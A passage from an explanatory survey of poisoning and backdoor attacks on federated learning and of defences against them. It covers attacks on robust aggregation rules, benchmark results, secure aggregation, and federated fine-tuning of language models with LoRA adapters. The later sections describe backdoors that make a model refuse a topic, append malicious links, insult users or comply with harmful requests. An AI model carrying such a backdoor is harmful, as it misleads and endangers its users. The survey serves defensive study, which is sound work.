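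Robust rules usually come with a mathematical guarantee that the combined update lies within some distance of the honest average. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) showed that an update can meet this guarantee and still point the wrong way. Training improves the model only if the update points roughly the same way as the honest average, which means that their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) must be positive.

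In one example, three honest clients propose updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. That is only 0.2 away from the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign, so the model gets worse.

This attack, called inner product manipulation, becomes easier late in training. The average honest gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences between clients remain, so more honest values have the opposite sign to the average. Against Krum, the attackers all send the same small reversed update. These updates have no distance between them, so their total distances are low and Krum tends to select one. The demonstration was close to a worst case for the server because the attackers knew the honest gradients and made up 12 of 25 clients for the median and 11 of 25 for Krum.

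*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack tailored to the server's rule. In each round, the attackers work out which way each weight would move without them. They then look for updates that the rule will still accept but that push each weight as far as possible the other way. For Krum, they craft one harmful update and place the other malicious updates close to it, so that many participants seem to support it.

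Fang and colleagues gave the server an advantage by assuming it knew the exact number of attackers. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the error rate of a digit classifier still rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. In these tests the attackers knew the aggregation rule but saw only their own clients' data and models. The results don't contradict the theorems about the median and the trimmed mean, which describe how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate but leave out constant factors that can determine whether the model is usable in practice.

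Fang and colleagues also tried a filter that removes updates that increase the loss on a validation set held by the server. It stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but was not effective against the one designed for Krum.

### When honest clients look like attackers

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* works only if honest updates vary enough to hide it. In federated learning, they often vary a lot because people type different things and hospitals treat different patients.

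Suppose one of ten hospitals specialises in a rare disease. For a weight that helps the model recognise the disease, the specialist proposes a change of 1.0 and the other nine propose changes close to zero. Plain averaging moves the weight by about 0.1 per round. The median barely moves it, and Krum never selects the specialist's update because it is far from the others. A rule that removes outliers can therefore keep the model from learning about the disease, even if every hospital is honest.

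In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this effect by training a digit classifier with 20 honest clients and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mixture of digits, accuracy under the median was 97.7%. When clients had different digits, it fell to 80.4% because the model learned only the two or three most common digits. Accuracy under Krum fell from 98.0% to 89.9%, while accuracy under plain averaging was almost 99% in both cases.

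In the mimic attack, malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, so that client's data has more influence on the model than everyone else's. With five attackers among 25 clients, models trained on uneven data reached 37% accuracy with Krum and 64% with the median. On even data, accuracy stayed above 90% with both.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggested bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small random groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. The averages resemble one another more than individual updates do, so a specialist hospital stands out less. But one attacker can corrupt the average of its group. With groups of two, if 10% of clients are malicious, up to 20% of the group averages can be corrupted. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping sometimes fails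 to make the inputs more alike, and that an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

No aggregation rule can fully solve this problem. Suppose a few clients send updates that differ from the rest. They may be attackers, or they may be honest clients with unusual data while an equal number of the ordinary-looking clients are attackers. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must produce the same model, and that model will be wrong in at least one of them.

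Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a lower bound. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of attackers. Two numbers, G and B, describe how much honest clients differ. At every setting of the weights, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most

G² + B² · (size of the average honest gradient)²

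The theorem also assumes that the average honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least some number μ. If G is above zero, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

(1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f) · G²

Here the error is the honest clients' average loss minus its lowest possible value. Any guarantee requires the share of attackers, f/n, to be below 1 / (2 + B²).

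With 50 clients and B = 1, the fraction in the middle is 10 / (50 − 30) = 0.5 for ten attackers and 16 / (50 − 48) = 8 for sixteen, so six more attackers make the unavoidable error 16 times as large. Seventeen attackers would be 34% of the clients, above the limit of one third, so no guarantee is possible. If honest clients all had the same data, the limit would be one half.

Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so these numbers do not apply to them directly. The bound also concerns average loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. But the underlying problem does not depend on the shape of the loss, and better filters cannot remove it without more information about the clients.

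### How the defences did in a common test

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in FLPoison, the benchmark in *SoK* whose attack results appeared earlier. They used two image datasets, with the data split evenly or unevenly among clients. Clients sent an update after a single pass of training in half of the runs, and after longer training in the other half. In total, there were 2,040 combinations.

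The table gives averages over these settings, in percent. Eight attacks were untargeted model poisoning, where higher accuracy means a better defence. The other seven were targeted data poisoning, some combined with manipulated weights, where a lower attack success rate (ASR) means a better defence. The DnC defence finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it.

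| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | ASR of data poisoning, MNIST | ASR of data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Bucketing (with Krum) | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
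| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| CRFL | 68.9 | 51.4 | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

FLAME came closest to stopping every kind of attack. FLTrust was the best defence against model poisoning, but backdoors on CIFAR-10 still worked almost half the time. Krum and Bulyan were designed to stop model poisoning but did badly against it, though they did well against backdoors.

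Compared with plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping barely reduced the success of backdoors, and bucketing did worse in every column. CRFL, the certified defence, did not lower the attack success rate by even one percentage point on MNIST, and raised it on CIFAR-10. Its proof may still be sound, since a certificate does not cover attacks that exceed its bound.

Defences can work much less well when data is uneven, meaning that it differs from client to client, and average results don't show this. In the MNIST runs with frequent updates, FLAME kept 94.4% accuracy under model poisoning when clients had similar data but only 55.0% when they did not. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 88.3% under the same change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. FLTrust did well partly because the test gave the server data from the same distribution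 as the clients' data. An operator whose clients have rare or private data may not be able to collect such a sample.

As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24 out of 50 participants, accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% for Krum and 20% for FLAME, but by only about 1% for FLTrust and DnC.

Two of the simplest model poisoning attacks, sending random noise and reversing the sign of the update, were among the most damaging. Fang and colleagues had found random noise almost harmless, but their noise imitated the spread of honest updates, while the noise in the benchmark could be as large as the attacker liked. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* cut average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6% but hardly affected CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the attack's formula, which gave shifts too small to do much damage on CIFAR-10.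 So a shift of 0.34 standard deviations, though large enough to control the median, may not ruin the model.

Most earlier attacks on robust rules require the malicious clients to coordinate in every round, which is difficult with thousands of infected phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack for clients that never communicate. Each malicious client computes an honest update and then adds a push in the opposite direction. It estimates how large a push will go unnoticed from how much the shared model has changed from round to round, because these changes become similar in size to the differences between honest clients as training goes on.

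With 20% of clients malicious, the XFED attack cut the accuracy of a digit classifier protected by FLAME from 93% to 14%, little better than guessing. Under the older rules, the median and Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by only about 12 percentage points in the same test. Most of the datasets were evenly distributed, so uneven data cannot explain FLAME's failure.

Only FLTrust kept the loss below ten points in all eight test settings. Mouri and colleagues object that FLTrust violates a basic principle of federated learning because it requires the server to hold training data. This objection is strong if the data would have to come from clients, as in a network of hospitals, but weaker if the server can gather suitable examples from volunteers or public sources.

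### When the server cannot see individual updates

All of these filters need each client's individual update, so they conflict with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

A common method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose three clients have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and −50. The first two agree on a secret random number, say 7, which the first adds to its update and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 20, and the second and third with 4. The server receives

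- 1.0 + 7 + 20 = 28.0
- 1.1 − 7 + 4 = −1.9
- −50 − 20 − 4 = −74.0

The total is −47.9, the same as without masks, but the masked numbers do not reveal any client's update to the server. In real systems, these numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so even a very large update does not stand out. The server can detect that the total is absurd and discard the whole round, but it cannot tell which client to exclude. Because it cannot see individual updates, it cannot take a median, compare neighbours, measure angles or cap an update's size. It could tell clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the instruction.

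Researchers have studied privacy and poisoning somewhat separately. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) found that most earlier surveys cover only one of the two. The best privacy method and the best poisoning defense may not work together when an operator combines them.

One compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups and filter the group totals. Like bucketing, this lets one attacker spoil a whole group, and smaller groups give each member less privacy.

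The server can also require clients to prove that their updates are small. A client first sends a commitment, which cryptographically fixes the update without revealing it. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the cap and reveals nothing else about it. The server checks the proof and also checks that the masked update matches the committed one, since otherwise a client could give a proof for one update and send another. Oversized updates, including those used in model replacement, fail these checks.

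The main drawback is the computation required on clients' devices. The proof has to cover every weight, so larger models require more work, and a phone has to repeat it in every round it joins. Designers can reduce this work by checking a random sample of the weights, but then a cheating client has some chance of passing. They can also limit each weight separately instead of limiting the norm, but the norm can then be much larger than the per-weight limit. In a model with a million weights, a limit of 0.01 per weight allows a norm of up to 10.

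A size proof does not show whether the client used real data, whether the labels were correct or whether the update contains a backdoor. It does not even show the update's direction, since −1.2 is as large as 1.2. The attackers in *A Little Is Enough* could easily pass such a check, because their updates are no larger than many honest ones. The previous section also described backdoors that an attacker built up while keeping updates under a size cap. In principle, a client could prove that it ran the whole training program correctly on a sealed dataset, but this would take far more computation, and a client with deliberately mislabelled pictures would still pass.

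Trusted hardware would let the server use any filter. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Clients first check a signed statement from the processor about which program is running in the enclave, then send updates encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program decrypts the updates, applies FLAME or another rule, and releases only the combined result.

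Everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program in the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing and memory access. Enclaves also tend to run programs more slowly, which is a particular problem for rules that compare every pair of large updates. Running a filter in an enclave doesn't make it better at detecting poisoned updates, so an update that gets past FLAME on an ordinary server will also get past it in an enclave.

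Enclaves on the clients' own devices could show that a client ran the official training program and did not edit the result. As long as attackers can't break the enclaves, this would stop much model poisoning, but not data poisoning, because the official program trains on whatever examples the client supplies.

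## How likely is poisoning in federated systems that are in use?

In many of the tests in the last two sections, the attacker controlled between a tenth and a half of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how many clients a real attacker could control and whether that would be enough to poison the model.

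### The dispute over attacker numbers

Sun and colleagues, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, simulated 3,383 clients, each holding about 100 images of one person's handwritten digits. The server picked 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read sevens written by 30 particular people as ones. The researchers compared attacks in which 3.3% of clients were malicious, an average of one attacker per round, with attacks in which 0.33% were, an average of one every ten rounds. They concluded that the attack weakens once fewer than 1% of clients are malicious.

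Simple defences also worked well. Capping the norm of each update at 3 stopped the backdoor even with an attacker in every round. The cap hardly affected ordinary accuracy, because 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. A cap of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor on its own, but adding a little noise weakened it further.

Wang and colleagues replied with edge-case backdoors, which needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients in simulations of 200 to 80,000 people. When they tested defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round, and even the version of the attack that changed only training data got past a cap on the size of updates. Krum blocked that version, but when the researchers also gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of the targeted planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them.

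Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that research on untargeted attacks usually assumed attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients. They put the realistic limit for a large phone system at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. They then designed stronger attacks than existing ones and tested them on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 or 50 per round.

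With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and 76.4% respectively. For handwritten characters, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but its results section gives about 5 and 2. With a cap on update size, every attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

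There are two reasons to be careful with the figures for plain averaging. First, they are the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined late in training could still score well. An operator would get that accuracy only by testing every version and keeping the best one. Second, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients in the CIFAR-10 test is a tenth of a client, so that percentage cannot describe a fixed group of attackers.

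More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only sabotage. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general has to counteract the updates of every honest client, but those updates do little to counteract a backdoor for rare inputs. In their appendix, they accept that an attacker can insert a backdoor by simply relabelling data, despite state-of-the-art defences. Their reassuring results therefore do little to weaken the argument of Wang and colleagues, although they do bear on whether anyone could control 0.5% of a large population.

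In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested six backdoor attacks under conditions less favourable to the attacks. They simulated 100 clients with uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. The server picked ten clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and no client scaled up its update. The researchers reported the average attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, rather than the final rate.

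The attacks became much less reliable. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, the edge-case backdoor still worked consistently, but model replacement, the distributed backdoor attack and Neurotoxin succeeded much less often. On a set of shopping records, the distributed attack often succeeded at one attacker share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat.

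Random client selection makes attacks harder when they need several malicious clients in the same round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the attack literature treats anything from 0.01% to 10% of clients as a practical share for an attacker to control. The 1% to 10% that some researchers call practical is ten to a thousand times as high as the limits Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed in 2021. Mouri and colleagues gave the XFED attack control of 20% of clients, even though it needs no coordination between them.

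### Phones and hospitals

Part of the disagreement comes from treating very different systems as if they were the same. A federation of phones has millions of clients, a small fraction of which take part in each round. A federation of hospitals or banks may have ten members, all of whom take part in every round.

The table compares three cases. The first is a made-up system of a million phones, 0.1% of them malicious. The second uses figures for a Japanese keyboard model from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's systems. Over 38 days, that model had 35.5 million phones available and used 6,500 per round. The attacker's share of those phones, 0.01%, is an assumption. The third case is a group of ten hospitals, one of them malicious. All clients have equal weight, selection is random, and S is the cap on the size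 of each update.

| | A million phones | Japanese Gboard model | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,550 (0.01%) | 1 (10%) |
| Clients per round | 1,000 | 6,500 | 10 |
| Attackers in an average round | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Rounds with at least one attacker | 63% | 48% | 100% |
| Furthest the attackers can push the model in 100 rounds | 0.1 S | 0.01 S | 10 S |

In the first case, the chance that all 1,000 selected phones are honest is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of rounds include at least one attacker. The last row multiplies the attackers' average share by 100 rounds and ignores honest clients, whose updates may counteract the attack. By this measure, the one malicious hospital has a hundred times as much influence as the thousand malicious phones. If the hospitals' updates were weighted by their number of records, a malicious hospital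 with 40% of the records would have four times that influence.

The table also shows a problem with applying the plain-averaging results of Shejwalkar and colleagues to a system the size of Gboard. They attribute the robustness of phone federations to the many rounds in which the server picks no attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, an attacker appears in only 0.5% of rounds when the server picks 50 clients per round, but in almost half when it picks 6,500. A single huge update can wreck the model unless the server caps the size of updates. With a cap, picking more clients makes little difference, because the number of honest updates grows in the same proportion.

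Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate $25 for a phone, so 0.01% of the phones (3,550) would cost an attacker about $89,000. Reaching the 0.5% that Wang and colleagues used would take 177,500 phones and $4.4 million. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, avoid Android's checks for abuse, and keep up with changes to the app and its training tasks. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that people with these skills could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware, and that an insider able to control 10% or more of the phones could probably control the server anyway. This argument is good for ordinary criminals but weaker for someone who wants to influence what a keyboard suggests. Poisoning a model for a less common language would also take far fewer phones.

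Attackers may not need to control any devices. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that untrusted data spread among honest clients is a practical threat. If people unknowingly train on poisoned examples from a public source, the cost of phones no longer limits the attack.

To study poisoning among hospitals or banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that train on data from many patients or customers, a few of whom supply poisoned data. The poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious people were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few. They did not test model poisoning by an institution because they considered it impractical. The institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside one of their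 networks for a long time.

A brief break-in near the end of training might be enough to plant a backdoor, since a single scaled update did so in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. To prevent this, the server would need to cap the size of updates or inspect them. Unlike the operators of phone-based systems, institutions know who the other members are and can demand an audit or expel a member. An attack is therefore probably less likely to come from any particular hospital than from some phone among millions, but an attack from a hospital could do much more damage.

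### Federated systems in use

Google, Apple and Meta have all built production federated learning systems for phones, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024). Gboard's older system, which trained on the phones, used secure aggregation and differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one participant's data can affect the result, and operators usually enforce that limit by capping each update and adding noise. Capping and noise are the two defences that Sun and colleagues tested, so a privacy measure can also protect against poisoning.

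*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) notes that a timer on each phone also limited how often the phone took part in training. The timer would restrain an attacker who only types poisoned text, but someone who controls the phone's software might be able to bypass it.

The older system did not select phones quite at random. Phones take part only when they are charging, are on Wi-Fi and have enough battery, and Daly and colleagues report that the server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were. Only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to the Japanese model. An attacker who kept many phones permanently plugged in could therefore have made a disproportionate share of the contributions.

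Google has since put a new system into production in which phones upload encrypted training examples and programs in server enclaves do all the training. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them evenly, which removes the advantage of devices that are always available. Because phones no longer submit weights, attackers can't use model replacement, but they can still poison the data.

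The protections that Daly and colleagues describe are for privacy. Google's staff cannot read the uploads, and Google publishes the training program so that outsiders can check how it handles data. A program in the enclave could in principle screen the examples for signs of poisoning, but an attacker could read the published screening rules too.

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning, but mostly against a lone attacker. Google measures how much influence one device can have with a value called zCDP, where lower is stricter, and the best English model from the new system had a value of 0.215. For devices acting together, the value grows with the square of their number. It is 21.5 for ten devices and 215,000 for a thousand, which is so high that the guarantee gives almost no protection.

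Daly and colleagues also cite federations of hospitals, which train on medical records, and federations of banks, which train fraud detectors. Intel's OpenFL framework can run each member's training in an enclave to prevent model poisoning.

Defences against poisoning seem to be uncommon. Chen and colleagues compared nine federated learning platforms from companies and found that seven, including WeBank's FATE, listed none. IBM's platform offers Krum, and Alibaba's offers Krum and Bulyan. But a platform's feature list doesn't show what defences its users run. Some of the products are mainly for simulations, operators can add their own rules, and the comparison counts differential privacy only as a privacy measure.

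### Evidence of real attacks

The dispute rests on simulations, and none of these studies reports a confirmed poisoning of a deployed federated system. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues present examples from health care, finance, connected devices and self-driving cars in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*. They describe their material as a mix of documented incidents, academic research and industry reports, so the title alone is not evidence that anyone has attacked a live system.

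The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that crude sabotage hasn't happened. If an attacker had made a popular keyboard suggest nonsense, millions of people would have seen it. A small loss of accuracy is harder to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without an attack.

The absence of reported backdoors is weak evidence that none have been planted. A wrong answer on a rare input looks like an ordinary mistake. With secure aggregation, the operator has no record of individual updates to search afterwards, and Google's new system also hides the uploaded examples from its staff. A company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that the public had heard of none after ten attacks.

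## What changes when the federated model is a language model?

Hospitals, banks and other organisations can use federated learning to adapt a large language model to documents they are not allowed to share. In the usual method, federated instruction tuning, each participant trains a LoRA adapter on its own private set of instructions and good responses while the base model stays frozen. The participant sends only the adapter to the server, which averages all the adapters and returns the result for the next round.

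The adapters are small compared with the model. In the experiments in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model has 6.7 billion weights and each adapter has 16.8 million, or 0.25% as many. Usually only a few organisations participate, so the risk is more like that of the ten hospitals in the previous section than that of a million phones.

### Averaging the two halves of an adapter

An adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the correction to the model. The server can average these products or average the Bs and As separately, and the two methods give different results.

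Suppose each matrix is a single number. One participant has B = 2 and A = 3, so its correction is 6. Another has B = 4 and A = 1, so its correction is 4. The average correction is 5. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets B = 3 and A = 2, and their product is 6. For two participants in general,

mean(B) · mean(A) = mean(BA) − (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) / 4

The last term disappears if both participants have the same B or the same A. Averaging the factors is less accurate but keeps the adapter small. The exact average of ten rank-8 corrections can have rank 80, which is too high to fit in a rank-8 adapter.

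This could matter for security because different factors can give the same product. An adapter with B = 20 and A = 0.3 also makes a correction of 6, so on its own it behaves like the first participant's. But averaging its factors with the second participant's gives 12 × 0.65 = 7.8 instead of 6. A malicious participant could send an adapter that passes every test of its behaviour and still distorts the average. Capping the size of each factor would limit the distortion. The experiments described below do not test whether such distortion makes backdoors easier to plant, so its practical importance is unclear.

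Filters that compare adapters have a related problem, because two adapters with different factors B and A may have the same product BA and so change the model in the same way. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, therefore computed BA before comparing adapters.

### What an attacker can aim for

An attacker can only make a classifier choose a wrong label, but could make a language model produce any text. For example, the attacker could use a topic as the trigger, so that the model refuses every request about that topic and answers everything else normally. Users may not suspect an attack, because well-behaved models also refuse some requests.

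Another goal is to make the model output fixed text, such as a sentence after each answer that invites the user to click on a malicious link. Chen and colleagues also tested backdoors that make the model insult the user.

Attackers may also seek harmful compliance, where the model helps with requests it should refuse. This attack doesn't need a trigger. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten participants fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, some of them on harmful conversations. With two malicious participants, the model's score on a test with harmful requests fell from 90.8 to 60.8 (higher is safer). With five, it fell to 45.8. With two malicious participants, the model's score for ordinary usefulness rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 out of 10, so an operator who checked only usefulness would have seen an improvement.

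Even when attackers use a trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests, the model can also start complying with harmful requests that lack the trigger. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA 2, the undefended models complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% of those without it. After most of the malicious adapters were filtered out, the models complied with at most 1% of the harmful requests without the trigger. The attack had mostly removed the model's safety training instead of hiding a backdoor in it.

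### Filtering adapters on the server

Safe-FedLLM trains a classifier to recognise malicious adapters. Before the federated training begins, the operator simulates honest and malicious participants and labels their adapters. The classifier looks at how B has changed in the model's first layer, and calculates the probability that the adapter is malicious:

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the list of changes, scaled to a standard length so that only their direction matters. Training sets the numbers in a and c, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The server gives suspicious adapters less weight in the average, and skips the round if too many look malicious.

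Honest adapters also change as training continues, so the classifier becomes less accurate in later rounds. In the version that worked best, each participant therefore trains a second "shadow" adapter, which the server uses only for detection and leaves out of the average.

With three malicious participants out of ten, this version raised the safety score from 51.7 to 91.9, about the same as without an attack. Usefulness hardly changed, going from 3.18 to 3.20. With a different set of honest conversations, the safety score rose from 49.4 to 79.4, compared with 84.8 without an attack.

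Older rules did much worse in the first of these tests, where Multi-Krum reached 60.2 and FLAME 52.5. But the server picked only three participants per round, which is hard for any rule that relies on a majority. If three of ten participants are malicious, at least two of the three picked will be malicious in 18% of rounds. Even if Krum assumed only one attacker, by the formula given earlier it would compare each update with 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours.

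Safe-FedLLM has weaknesses. The operator needs examples of malicious adapters, and Tao and colleagues took theirs from the same two collections of harmful conversations that they used for the attacks, so a different attack might leave a different pattern. The operator also has to train a new classifier for each base model, and all participants must start from the same random adapter, because the changes to B depend on the A it is paired with.

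A malicious participant could also try to get around the defence by training its shadow adapter on clean data and its real adapter on harmful data. Tao and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

FedGraph needs no examples of attacks. It assumes that malicious participants' adapters resemble one another because they share a goal, while honest participants' adapters vary more because their data differs. The server links two participants if their updates point in similar directions, meaning the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.8. It then calculates how many links each participant has, how often that participant lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. The server groups participants with similar numbers and excludes those outside the majority group.

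In one example with ten participants, the four malicious ones were all linked to each other, while the six honest ones had no links. The honest updates were all different, but having no links gave them identical numbers, so they formed the majority group. FLAME trusts a group of similar updates, which here can be the malicious ones. In tests of the insult backdoor on LLaMA 2, FLAME excluded 16% of malicious updates and 50% of honest ones, while FedGraph excluded 95.5% and 2.3%, respectively.

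Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger, with four of the ten participants malicious and half of each attacker's data poisoned. On LLaMA 2, FedGraph cut the ASR of insult backdoors from 44–92% to zero, and that of refusal backdoors from 40–91% to 0–18%. The paper's abstract gives a general figure of below 10%, but its results include several exceptions. For backdoors meant to make the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews, the ASR was still about 37–46% with FedGraph. Most of that is probably ordinary error, because the same models misjudged 34–45% of reviews without the trigger.

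The utility results do not show that FedGraph preserves a useful model, because none of the models scored well enough to be worth using. FedGraph had the best scores, with a perplexity of 353, compared with more than 100,000 for plain averaging, FLAME and another filter, FreqFed. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was only about 0.01 for all four.

FedGraph also depends on having several attackers to compare. With only one, it caught 30% to 40% of the malicious updates. Missing the rest did little harm, because a single attacker's backdoor reached an average ASR of only about 10% even without a defence. A more worrying result came from a test with three attackers, where FedGraph caught only 17% of malicious updates for one type of trigger and the ASR was 34%, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

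Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about FedGraph faces a trade-off, because using fewer participants or less poisoned data makes the attack harder to detect but also weaker. They did not test attackers who deliberately make their adapters differ from one another. Such an attack might work like the constrain-and-scale method from 2018, which adds a term to the training loss to help an update get past a known filter.

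### Poisoned examples among honest participants

Honest participants can also plant a backdoor by unknowingly training on poisoned examples. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* reports an attack success rate above 70% when 2% of every participant's examples were poisoned. Krum and FreqFed stopped the backdoor only when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. Excluding participants makes little sense when most of them are affected, and it throws away their clean examples.

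Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, proposed removing the poisoned examples before training starts. Their method uses the fact that a backdoor connects many different inputs to one output. Networks learn such simple connections quickly, and the resulting gradients have a recognisable pattern. The method has four steps:

1. For each of its examples, a participant calculates the gradient for a small part of the adapter. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Backdoor examples tend to have more of the slow ones.
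2. The participant groups examples with similar mixtures and sends the server the average of the largest group.
3. The server groups these averages in the same way and sends everyone the average of its own largest group, as a reference for clean data.
4. Each participant groups its examples again, together with the reference, and keeps only those that end up in the same group as the reference.

The reference helps participants whose own data is too scarce or too heavily poisoned for them to sort alone. In one test, 40% of participants had mostly clean data and the other 60% had data that was 70% poisoned. Using the reference raised the share of poisoned examples the participants found from 11% to 99%. This worked because the poison came from two different attackers, each affecting 30% of the participants, so the clean participants were still the largest group. A single attacker who affected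 the same 60% could have taken control of the reference.

In the main experiments, 10% of each of the 25 participants' examples were poisoned, and the backdoor added a sentence with a malicious link. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to almost 100% across 16 combinations of dataset and trigger type. With ProtegoFed, it was zero in all 16. Accuracy on ordinary questions never fell by more than one percentage point and rose in nine of the 16 cases. Filtering took about 13 seconds.

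A fixed sentence is a favourable test, however, because it fits the assumption that many inputs produce one output. A model that complies with harmful requests gives a different answer to each one, so the same pattern may not appear.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how ProtegoFed works and uses four different outputs for the same trigger. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But the backdoor succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defence, so the test gives little information about how ProtegoFed would perform against a more capable attacker.

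ProtegoFed also relies on participants to filter their own data, and a malicious participant can skip the filtering. When up to 40% of participants were malicious and sent false averages, the honest ones still found at least 99% of their poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues added FreqFed on the server to deal with the malicious participants' own adapters.

### Exchanging adapters without a server

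Decentralised fine-tuning has no server. Each participant, or node, sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. Participants don't need to trust a central operator, but backdoors can spread from one honest node to another.

Suppose a backdoor requires a certain weight to be 1, and all honest nodes have it at 0. An honest node with three neighbours, one of them malicious, averages four adapters and gets 0.25. In the next round, it passes this weight on to neighbours that have no contact with the attacker, and the attacker's new adapter raises the honest node's weight to 0.31. If the attacker ignores everyone else's adapters and honest training does not pull the weight back, every honest node's weight approaches 1.

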